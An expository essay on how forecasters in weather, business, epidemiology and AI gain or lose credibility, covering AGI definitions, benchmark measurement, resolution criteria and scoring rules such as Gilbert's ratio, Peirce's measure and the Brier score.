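# How Forecasting Communities Earn and Lose Credibility: Weather, Business, Epidemics and AI Risk

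## What forecasters claim and why anyone believes them

A forecasting community is a group of people who use shared methods to make public predictions that they want others to act on. Weather forecasters formed an early one in the nineteenth century, business forecasters and epidemic modellers later formed their own separately, and another has formed around artificial intelligence over the past decade. AI forecasters make two kinds of claim. A timeline forecast gives a date when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and a risk forecast gives the probability that AI will cause a stated harm by a stated date.

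Forecasters in all these communities must ask for trust before anyone knows the outcome, because the people who need forecasts can't wait for it. A farmer has to decide about the hay today, and a health ministry has to order vaccine months before the winter. Charlatans ask for the same trust. Pietruska's *Looking Forward* (2017), a history of prediction in the United States from the 1860s to the 1920s, puts crop and business forecasters alongside "weather prophets", utopian novelists and fortune-tellers, who all sold visions of the future in the same decades. A single prediction could make or break a reputation, which is a bad way to tell honest forecasters from frauds because a lucky guess counts as much as a sound method.

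### Authority and its supports

A forecaster has authority when people believe their forecasts and act on them before knowing the outcome. Three things can support that authority. The forecaster may have a track record that compares all their past forecasts, including the misses, with what happened. An institution such as a government office or a university may vouch for them. Or they may use a method that others can inspect, so that a sceptic can redo the calculation and find any weak step.

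A track record, an accountable employer and written reasoning need not come together, though people often assume they do. An anonymous user of Metaculus, a website that collects probabilities on public questions and scores them once the answer is known, may have hundreds of scored forecasts but no employer who answers for them and no written reasoning. Some of the best records there now belong to AI agents. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) counted them in five of the top ten places in the site's summer tournament in August 2026. He works with a company that builds such agents, but anyone can check the leaderboard without knowing how an agent arrived at its forecasts.

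The AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, comes closer to having a method but no track record. Its forecasting model is on a public website. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their original way of setting the model's key quantity had "huge weaknesses". The model worked from the length of task that AI can complete, but nobody knows what length would show that an AI could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length would. Readers can dispute the model because the group published it, but publishing it did not make it right. Less than three months later, the group reported that even the model's most aggressive version had given a probability of under 4% to a speed-up in AI progress that the group now believed had happened.

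Evidence for that speed-up came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal data but kept the right to redact. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publication could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose these redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This disclosure helps, but outsiders still cannot rework the estimate and have to decide whether to trust METR.

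Forecasters can also keep their authority without any of the three, because of a reputation they earned at something else. Philip Tetlock, the University of Pennsylvania professor whose forecasting tournaments made the subject respectable, gave a reason at a June 2026 panel, as reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026). He said high-status forecasters have little incentive to state numbers, since the best they can do is tie and they may well lose standing. Avoiding forecasts that can be graded protects their reputation, because no one can score them as wrong.

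### The terms of a check

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, such as "there is a 70% chance of rain in Leeds tomorrow." A scenario projection is a statement about what would happen under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions are expected to occur. "If schools stay open all winter, 900 people a week will need hospital beds by February" is a projection. If the city closes its schools in December and fewer people need beds in February, that does not show the projection was wrong.

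Many AI forecasts sit somewhere between the two. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect what they call a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If governments impose one, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong, and a critic who scores it as a miss will make a mistake that epidemic modellers know well.

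Lead time is how far ahead of an event someone makes a forecast. A forecast issued on Monday for Friday has a lead time of four days and is usually less accurate than one issued on Thursday. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting panels and studies their accuracy, asked about both short and long lead times in one survey. It asked how long a software task, measured in human working time, an AI model would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. It also asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, which the survey defined as affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert's answer to the first question was 3.4 hours, and a new model had reached 3 hours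 and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The median expert's answer to the second was 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century, so it may be decades before anyone can check that forecast.

A baseline is a forecast that takes no expertise, such as "tomorrow will be like today" or "the trend will continue". Skill is how much better a forecaster does than the baseline. Suppose that using today's temperature as the forecast for tomorrow gives an average error of 4 degrees, and a forecaster's average error is 3. The forecaster has removed a quarter of the error, so their skill is one quarter. Someone in a desert who forecasts "dry" every morning will be right almost every day but has no skill, because anyone could do the same. This kind of accuracy has misled people. The US Army's tornado forecasts of 1884 were impressively accurate in large part because tornadoes are rare.

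Calibration means that events a forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A calibrated forecast isn't necessarily useful. Where it rains three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every day is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which days are more likely to be wet.

Checking calibration also takes many outcomes. AGI will arrive at most once, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) concludes that nobody's calibration on it can be checked. The report adds that AI researchers know the field but have no record as forecasters, that proven forecasters tend not to know the field, and that no evidence shows how to weigh one group against the other. RAND, the American policy research organisation, published the report and vouches for it. Language models drafted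 most of the prose, and RAND's staff checked it and took responsibility for the errors.

### Three older fields

Official weather forecasting dates from the 1860s. Robert FitzRoy, who ran the British government's meteorological department, began publishing daily forecasts in the newspapers in 1861. His successors dropped them in 1866 and brought them back in 1879. In the United States, the Army's Signal Service started issuing national forecasts in 1871, which it cautiously called "probabilities". The civilian Weather Bureau took over the work in 1891 and campaigned against the private weather prophets who competed with it. Computers were first used for forecasting in an experiment in 1950 and became routine later that decade. From the 1990s, national centres ran ensembles, which combine many model runs, to produce probabilities based partly on physics.

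Commercial business forecasting took shape mostly between 1900 and the early 1930s. Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* follows its founders, among them Roger Babson, John Moody and the economist Irving Fisher, who competed to sell investors their distinctive methods of prediction. Some had university backing, as the Harvard Economic Service did. They prospered in the boom after the First World War, and almost all of them failed to foresee the crash of 1929, but the trade survived. Friedman credits them with making economic prediction a central business activity, which counts against the view that failure drives bad forecasters out.

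Regular, scored forecasting came late to epidemic modelling. In 1866 William Farr, the statistician at England's General Register Office, correctly predicted from the curve of past cases that an outbreak of cattle plague would soon decline. Mathematicians and physicians worked out equations for the spread of infection in the first decades of the twentieth century, but for decades afterwards modellers explained epidemics more than they forecast them in public. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched a flu forecasting challenge in 2013. In 2020 the COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting weekly forecasts from dozens of teams and combining them into an ensemble, while a related hub gathered scenario projections.

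Forecasters in different fields relied on different sources of credibility. Weather forecasters had government backing long before they had much skill, business forecasters sold their methods, and epidemic modellers had respected equations for decades before anyone regularly scored their forecasts.

### Who forecasts AI

Research groups do much of the organised work. The AI Futures Project publishes dated forecasts and has begun to grade itself. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that real progress on their measurable predictions was about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. Epoch AI collects data on computing power, company revenue and benchmark scores, and checks others' past predictions. Its *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level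 AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. METR mostly measures what models can do. Its task time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about this measure, and other forecasters extrapolate it.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold pool the estimates of anyone who wants to take part. According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though they note that the site's definition of AGI is easier to meet than many others. Superforecasters are people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, on questions that resolved within a year or so. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes both superforecasters and AI experts, and in spring 2026 the superforecasters'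 median year for AGI was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts.

Academic surveys have the most respondents. Since 2016, when 352 people answered, the research project AI Impacts, which published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every possible task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The respondents know the subject, but most do not forecast for a living.

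Company leaders make the boldest claims and have the most to gain from being believed. According to RAND, some of them expected AGI within one to four years as of early 2026. Their recent forecasts have been too accurate to dismiss just because they benefit from being believed. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters and academic researchers had expected slower progress than occurred. Todd also scored his own forecasts and found that most of his misses underestimated progress.

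These forecasters therefore give dates of 2027, 2033, 2047 and 2050 for when AI will match human workers. Part of the spread comes from differences in the question asked. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labour, the median answer was 2116. But Sarma and colleagues argue that much disagreement remains once definitions are fixed, even between people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data.

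### What already rests on these forecasts

Several AI companies have written rules that call for stronger safeguards once their models reach certain abilities, and at Anthropic one of those abilities is doing AI research autonomously. Someone has to judge whether a model has reached them. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators, who like the company had seen the confidential material, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

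Scripps News reported METR's companion estimate, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, the day it came out, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Five days later Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier, naming the METR report as their biggest single reason. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put even odds on a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029; now all of them thought 2027 likely. They called for a pause or a marked slowing of frontier AI development, ideally across the whole industry and then by international agreement. They also warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors. Readers can follow their extrapolation step by step, but it depends on METR's estimate. METR would not have been surprised by a figure anywhere from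 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and the estimate rests on evidence that Anthropic withheld.

Governments use forecasts more loosely. Sarma and colleagues recount that in policy exercises in 2024, participants' recommendations changed dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had. The RAND researchers put little weight on any particular year and more on trends in computing power and investment. They advise officials to treat AI forecasts as defence planners treat a possible war, preparing for whatever is plausible and serious without first agreeing on its probability. Forecasters then need only be credible about what might happen. This approach suits contingency planning, but it is less help to a company deciding whether its threshold applies, or to anyone deciding whether to halt a training run this month, because those decisions need a yes or a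 no.

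## Writing a forecast that can be graded

People can learn from a forecast only if they later agree on what it meant and whether it came true. A forecaster can make that easier by writing down the event, the date, the probability, the resolution criteria, the source of the evidence, and who will judge the outcome, and by saving a copy that nobody can edit.

The event needs careful wording because people can read the same question and forecast different things. For a survey of predictions about 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked for the combined "annualized revenue" of three AI companies at the end of the year, meaning the yearly rate at which money was then coming in. For companies growing this fast, that rate is very different from the total for the year. Epoch AI read the 33 written explanations submitted with the answers and found that nine people were clearly forecasting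 the yearly rate and two the total, while the other 22 left it unclear.

A forecast without a date can't be marked wrong, because its author can always reply "not yet". The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. In 2018 its writers predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Without a deadline, they could then have claimed a success, even though a reader who had prepared for it in 2019 would have been three years early.

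A probability tells readers how sure the forecaster is. Without one, "AI will do this by 2028" reads the same whether the forecaster is 55% or 95% sure. When the forecast is a date or a quantity, a range shows the forecaster's uncertainty.

Resolution criteria settle borderline cases before anyone has a reason to argue about them. They should also specify the source and the date on which its figure counts. For example, the AI Digest's median forecaster expected a top score of 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document. Epoch AI first reported the result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error.

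If a forecast doesn't name a specific judge, people may reject the verdict or decline to take part. A market on Manifold, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, was to pay out if "industry experts" agreed that it had happened. One trader wanted to bet but refused those terms because they considered industry experts biased. A forecaster who can edit the text can also reword or delete a failed prediction. The State of AI Report promises never to change its original wording, but a copy on a site its publishers don't control would be better evidence that the wording hasn't changed.

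### Words in place of numbers

A forecaster who writes "likely" leaves each reader to guess the probability. In March 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of those officials, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a senior State Department planner asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the planner, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

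Kent and his colleague Max Foster drew up a chart that tied "almost certain" to about 93%, "probable" to about 75%, "probably not" to about 30%, and so on. Some officials laughed at it. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", thought it gave language a false precision. Kent gave up hope of printing it in every estimate.

In a later experiment, NATO intelligence analysts gave 23 officers, all used to reading intelligence reports, sentences that differed only in the phrase expressing likelihood, such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia". Each officer wrote down the probability they took the sentence to mean. The answers varied widely for most phrases, though not for "better than even". The officers knew Kent's chart but did not follow it. People often credit this experiment to Kent, but it does not appear in his essay, where his evidence was the Yugoslav estimate.

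A larger survey from the same time as the essay suggests that people agree more on the meaning of some words than others. Wark collected answers from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. Nine in ten analysts put "probably" within ten points of 75%, but only half agreed that closely on "serious possibility". The policy officers, who had to act on such reports, tended to assign the words lower odds than the analysts did.

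Even "probably" is too vague to grade. Wark gives its agreed meaning as 60 to 80%. Suppose a forecaster says "probably" about a hundred events and sixty of them happen. The forecaster is calibrated if the word meant 60%, but overconfident by 20 percentage points if it meant 80%.

### What counts as AGI

A forecast needs a clearly defined event as well as a numerical probability. "A 50% chance of AGI by 2035" gives a probability and a date, but forecasters use "AGI" to mean very different achievements.

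| What has to happen | Median date | Who answered, and when |
|---|---|---|
| An AI passes set tests, among them a Turing test, a school maths exam and an old video game ("weakly general AI") | September 2027 | Metaculus users, October 2026 |
| An AI passes a long Turing test with well-informed judges | May 2029 | Metaculus users, October 2025 |
| An AI passes harder tests and assembles a model car ("general AI") | November 2030 | Metaculus users, October 2026 |
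| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence") | 2047 | AI researchers, 2023 |
| Affordable AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if this century | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 |
| "Full automation of labour" | 2116 | AI researchers, 2023 |

Different people gave these dates at different times, so the fairest comparison is between the two from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Those two are 69 years apart, although both questions were about machines taking over all human work. According to Sarma and colleagues, changing how a question is framed can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

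The choice of definition also changes how fast opinion seems to be moving. In October 2025 the median Metaculus forecast was October 2027 for the "first weakly general AI system" and June 2033 for "general AI". Over the next year the first date moved about six weeks earlier and the second more than two and a half years earlier. A journalist reporting "the Metaculus date for AGI" could therefore describe either a small shift or a large one.

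A platform has to choose events that someone can observe, so its target is narrower than what most people mean by AGI. Manifold's question *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the full Metaculus rules for "general AI". One system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to unmask it, assemble a scale model of a 1979 Ferrari from written instructions, and reach set scores on tests of knowledge and programming. A machine could do all that and still be unable to run a hospital ward. Sarma and colleagues think such narrowing makes the dates on these platforms earlier than those in surveys. They also distinguish when a capability first exists from when it changes the economy. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

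Even careful readers mix up the labels. Müller and Bostrom's survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They later wished they had said what "most" meant, and whether they were counting professions or the people who work in them. The 2023 survey used the same label for machines that beat humans at every task. In their chapter on methods, Sarma and colleagues attach the 2016 definition to the 2023 dates, though their summary uses the right one. Anyone who read only the chapter would think AI researchers expected a much weaker machine to take until 2047.

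### Whether a trend measures one thing

Some forecasters extend a trend instead of defining AGI. They take a series of test scores, or METR's task time horizon, and estimate when it will cross a threshold. This works only if the series measures the same thing throughout. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to build such a forecast and concluded that the public record could not support it without strong extra assumptions. He had collected 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, such as releases, results and corrections, up to 12 August 2026, and he found three bottlenecks.

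Predicting a system's ability from the computing power used to train it requires both figures, and only 7 of the 62 systems had both. Developers of closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, had mostly not disclosed how much computing power they used, and METR's ability figures covered none of the 35 models that anyone can download. These gaps follow company policy, so a forecaster can't treat them as random.

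Second, the tests change. METR replaced the first version of its time-horizon measure with a new one, and seven systems had results on both. For each doubling of the time horizon on the old version, the new one showed growth of about 2.3 times. A forecaster who joined the two series would see progress speed up at the join even if nothing about the models had changed. With only seven systems, the true figure could be anywhere from just over 2, which would hardly matter, to 2.6. Costa estimates that it would take about 31 shared systems to reliably detect a difference half as large as the one observed.

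Third, the evidence comes from few sources, with 52 of the 71 measurements in his record coming from METR's programme. A flaw in its tasks or scoring would affect all 52, so agreement among them wouldn't rule one out.

A model's score can change while the model stays the same, because it also depends on the version of the test, the instructions and tools the model gets, how much computing it may use to answer, and who or what marks the answers. The choice of scale also affects how scores on different tests relate. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In plain percentages, one extra point on MMLU went with about 1.3 extra points on MMLU-Pro. On a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, a gain on one test went with a nearly equal gain on the other.

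Costa chose the systems himself, and his comparisons are small. They show that the public record isn't enough to establish that these scores measure one stable quantity, though the scores still might. AI companies may also hold much better data. But a forecaster can address the problem now by naming the test version, the model's tools and its computing budget, and by saying what will happen to the forecast if the test changes.

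### When the criteria break

Good criteria can still fail if the thing they refer to disappears. The AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion risk from medium to high during 2025. The median forecaster gave this a 40% chance. In April OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk categories, and the question ended without an answer. OpenAI controlled the scale, so it could end the question without meaning to. The organisers could have guarded against this by specifying that the answer would be no if OpenAI dropped the category, or by naming an outside body to make the rating.

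The Metaculus question on weakly general AI has a similar weakness. One of its conditions refers to the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test competition that is no longer held, as *On the Loebner Silver Prize* notes. Metaculus staff have had to work out the standard for the medal from transcripts of old contests. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, closed as "Ambiguous".

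Under the rules, the "general AI" question can resolve yes in three ways: a public demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two experts the author picks. The vote can handle cases that nobody foresaw. Relying on the developers' statement is riskier, because a company that wants to be first can settle the question by announcing that it has built general AI.

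### Who does the grading

The State of AI Report grades its own predictions, publishes a reason for each verdict, and advises readers to treat its partial credits with suspicion. It counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025. Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count, 57% if a partial counts as half a hit, and 67% if a partial counts as a full hit.

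The choice of whether to give half credit matters most for the 2025 predictions, which produced 2 hits, 5 partials and 3 misses, a rate of 20% on full hits and 45% with half credit. The scorecard defines a partial as a prediction that got the direction right but failed a specific condition, which would be a miss under criteria written in advance. Half credit may still show whether the forecaster understands the field, so a fair scorecard gives both figures, as this one does. But it doesn't account for probabilities, so a correct safe prediction scores the same as a correct bold one.

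Outside graders have less reason to be generous, but they choose which forecasts to grade. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled 5 of 11 and marked only one correct, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A 20% rate on five claims chosen for loudness is weak evidence about AI forecasters in general, and can't fairly be compared with the State of AI Report's 48%. The best arrangement is for the forecaster to publish every forecast in advance and for someone else to grade them all, so that nobody with a stake in the result chooses which forecasts to grade or how generously to grade them.

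### Rewriting one claim

Among the ledger's misses is a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which it lists as "AI writes 90% of code" by 2025. Two strangers could easily grade those words differently. One might look at a single AI company and the other at all the software in the world. One might count every line that a programmer accepted from an AI's suggestions, and the other only code that no human touched. Here is a version for 2027, with an invented probability:

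> There is a 30% chance that at least three of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will state, in documents they file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2027, that AI wrote 90% or more of the company's new code over a period of at least three months.

The criteria then settle likely disputes. "AI wrote" means whatever each company counts as written by AI. A range counts only if its lower end is at least 90%. "Nearly all" does not count, nor does a figure for one department. A company that publishes no figure or stops filing counts as a no. Two named people who neither work for these companies nor own shares in them read the filings separately in January 2028. If they disagree, a named third person decides. The forecaster posts the whole text on a public forecasting site and saves a copy with an independent web archive the same day.

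The rewritten forecast is about what companies will report, so a company that reports nothing counts as a no even if AI writes all its code. The forecaster should therefore give it a lower probability than the broader claim. Companies may also choose a counting method that flatters them. A forecaster who cares about the broader change could add a second question that relies on a different source, such as a survey of programmers, and publish both before the year begins.

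## Choosing a baseline and a score

After judges have ruled on a set of forecasts, someone has to turn the rulings into a score. The simplest way is to count the correct forecasts. In 1884 this method made Sergeant John Finley, who studied tornadoes for the US Army Signal Corps, look almost infallible. Within six months his critics had worked out better methods, which meteorologists still use.

### Finley's tornadoes

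From March to May 1884 Finley studied the weather maps that the Signal Corps drew each morning and afternoon. For each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, he stated whether conditions were "favorable" or "unfavorable" for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. He counted a "favorable" forecast as right only if a funnel cloud passed clearly inside the district during that period. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, combined all 2,803 forecasts in one table:

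| | Tornado seen | No tornado seen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times (96.6%). If he had predicted "no tornado" every time, he would have been right 2,752 times (98.2%). A month after he published his results, a letter in *Science* signed "G" pointed out that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and average 95%. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that "G" was the geologist G. K. Gilbert, who published a fuller critique in September.

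Gilbert objected that Finley had treated "no tornado" as if it were as hard to forecast as "tornado". He therefore left out the 2,680 occasions when Finley had correctly forecast no tornado. On the other 123, Finley had forecast a tornado, or someone had seen one, or both. Finley was right on 28 of those, a ratio of 0.228.

Some of the 28 could have been luck. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, or 1.8%, so anyone who scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random would expect to get 1.82 of them right. Gilbert subtracted this number from the top and bottom of the ratio:

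(28 − 1.82) ÷ (123 − 1.82) = 0.216

He called the result the ratio of success. It is 1 for a perfect forecaster and averages about 0 for random guessing. Finley's 0.216 is far below 96.6%, but his 28 hits were a real achievement, since random guessing would have produced about two. Gilbert thought the forecasts showed encouraging progress.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed another measure in November. He imagined that two people had answered Finley's questions between them, one who was infallible and one who said "tornado" at random a fixed fraction of the time. His measure was the share of the questions the infallible person must have answered to produce Finley's table.

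Let *i* be that share and *j* the fraction of the time that the ignorant person says "tornado". When a tornado occurred, the infallible person always forecast it and the ignorant one sometimes did, so *i* + (1 − *i*)*j* = 28/51 = 0.549. When no tornado occurred, only the ignorant person could have forecast one, so (1 − *i*)*j* = 72/2,752 = 0.026. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *i* = 0.523. Finley's record is what one would expect if an infallible forecaster had answered 52% of the questions and someone who said "tornado" about one time in eighteen had answered the rest.

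The two measures differ mainly in how much a false alarm lowers the score. Gilbert compared Finley's 72 false alarms with his 28 hits, so they lower it a lot, whereas Peirce compared them with the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, so they barely change it. The table below shows how each measure would change if Finley had forecast differently. In the coin-toss case, which Stephenson (2000) proposed in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, Finley tosses a coin after each tornado forecast and withdraws about half of them.

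| | Percent correct | Gilbert | Peirce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley's actual forecasts | 96.6% | 0.216 | 0.523 |
| "No tornado" every time | 98.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Half of Finley's tornado forecasts withdrawn by coin toss | 97.4% | 0.150 | 0.261 |
| Finley's forecasts with twice as many false alarms | 94.0% | 0.130 | 0.497 |

Tossing a coin to decide whether to keep each of Finley's tornado forecasts would have destroyed information but raised his percent correct. It would have lowered both of the newer measures. Doubling the false alarms cuts Gilbert's measure by 40% and Peirce's by only 5%. Peirce's measure suits people who can take shelter easily, while Gilbert's suits a public that may stop listening after too many false alarms. Another critic, Nichols, argued in 1890 that a tornado warning could be justified at a probability too low for an ordinary forecast, because so much more was at stake.

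Finley also invited several people to join the discussion, including H. Allen Hazen. In *Verification of Tornado Predictions*, Hazen examined Finley's forecasts for June 1885, which had 8 hits, 32 false alarms and 13 misses, or 15% by Gilbert's simple ratio. Hazen objected that a tornado five miles outside the forecast district counted twice against Finley, as a false alarm in one district and a miss in the next. He gave partial credit for near misses and for other destructive storms, which raised the score to 49%. His objection was reasonable, but he chose the weights after seeing the results, so nobody can tell how much the results influenced them.

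The climatologist Wladimir Köppen doubted that any single number could sum up a forecaster's performance and preferred to compare the weather that followed opposite forecasts. In Hamburg in the summer of 1883, warm weather followed 17% of the "warm" forecasts issued a month ahead and 14% of the "cold" ones, so the month-ahead forecasts contained almost no information. For daily forecasts, the figures were 77% and 0%.

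### Scoring probabilities

Köppen applied the same test to Finley. Tornadoes followed 28% of the "favorable" forecasts and 0.9% of the "unfavorable" ones, so a tornado was about 33 times as likely after a "favorable" forecast. That distinction is useful, but a forecaster scored on percent correct does best to forecast "no tornado" in both cases, because even when the chance of a tornado is 28%, "no tornado" is right 72% of the time. Finley could have raised his percentage by forecasting a tornado only when he thought one more likely than not, which might have been almost never in his three months of forecasts.

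Glenn Brier, a statistician at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to say anything except what they believed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, then averaging over all the forecasts. In its usual modern form, for *n* forecasts of a yes-or-no event:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *x*)²

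Here *p* is the stated probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Brier also counted the squared error for "no rain", so his own scores are twice as large.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain. If they say 70%, they have a 70% chance of a squared gap of 0.09 and a 30% chance of a squared gap of 0.49, so their expected score is 0.21. The table shows their expected score if they say something else. It also shows results for two other scoring methods, the unsquared gap and percent correct, which counts anything over 50% as a forecast of rain.

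| Forecaster says | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected plain gap (lower is better) | Expected percent correct (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.46 | 70% |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 | 70% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.38 | 70% |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 70% |

Only the Brier score gives a forecaster who believes 70% the best expected score for saying 70%. With the plain gap, they do better by exaggerating to 100%. Percent correct is the same whether they say 60% or 100%, so it gives them no reason to be honest about how sure they are. With the Brier score, honesty is best for any belief. If a forecaster believes *q* and says *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

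Brier's colleagues tried the score on experimental rain forecasts, and some disliked it. He attributed much of the criticism to disappointment at how rarely anyone could forecast rain with confidence. In one set of 85 forecasts, rain fell only about half the time when the forecaster had given it a probability of 80% or more.

A Brier score means little alone, because some events are easier to forecast than others. The skill score compares it with a baseline:

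skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A forecaster who does no better than the baseline has a skill of 0, and a perfect one has a skill of 1. In Brier's worked example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. On his doubled scale the forecaster scored 0.19, while someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The forecaster's skill is therefore 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 0.55. But nobody knew beforehand that it would rain three times in ten. If past records had suggested 20%, the baseline would have scored 0.44, and the forecaster's skill would have been 0.57. Henry Clayton, a meteorologist in Massachusetts, argued in 1889 for using past records. That baseline gives forecasters the credit they should get for foreseeing an unusually wet month.

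The same calculation gives Finley two very different skill scores. If "favorable" means 100% and "unfavorable" means 0%, his Brier score is 0.034. Someone who gave every district the average chance of 1.8% would have scored 0.018, so Finley's skill is −0.90. If he had instead said 28% and 0.9%, his skill would have been 0.14. That second figure is slightly inflated because it uses percentages he could have learned only from the results. Still, most of the difference comes from how he stated his forecasts, since he sorts the days the same way in both cases.

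Even with a proper score, the choice of baseline remains open. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that, for a wide class of scores, a proper score cannot give the same grade to everyone who repeats a single number regardless of the weather, even though they all show equal ignorance of what makes one day differ from another. If every constant forecast earned the same grade, a forecaster who believed that today's chance was just the average would lose nothing by stating some other number. Some constant forecasts will therefore always score better than others, and a forecaster can look skilful when compared with a weak one. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring a forecaster to beat the best constant forecast.

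### How meteorologists made scoring routine

Weather services use two main baselines. Persistence is the forecast that the weather will stay as it is now. Climatology is the long-run average for the place and season, so if it has rained on 20% of April days, climatology gives a 20% chance of rain for every day in April. Persistence is usually harder to beat a few hours ahead, and climatology a week or more ahead. Clayton thought everyone ought to know the climate where they lived, so a forecast had value only if it did better than that knowledge.

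Starting in 1886, Germany's marine weather service kept detailed tables of forecasts and outcomes. Clayton urged the American service to do something similar, but according to Murphy, meteorologists mostly ignored the work of the 1880s and then reinvented it. Gilbert's simple ratio reappeared in 1949 as the "threat score" and again in 1975 as the "critical success index".

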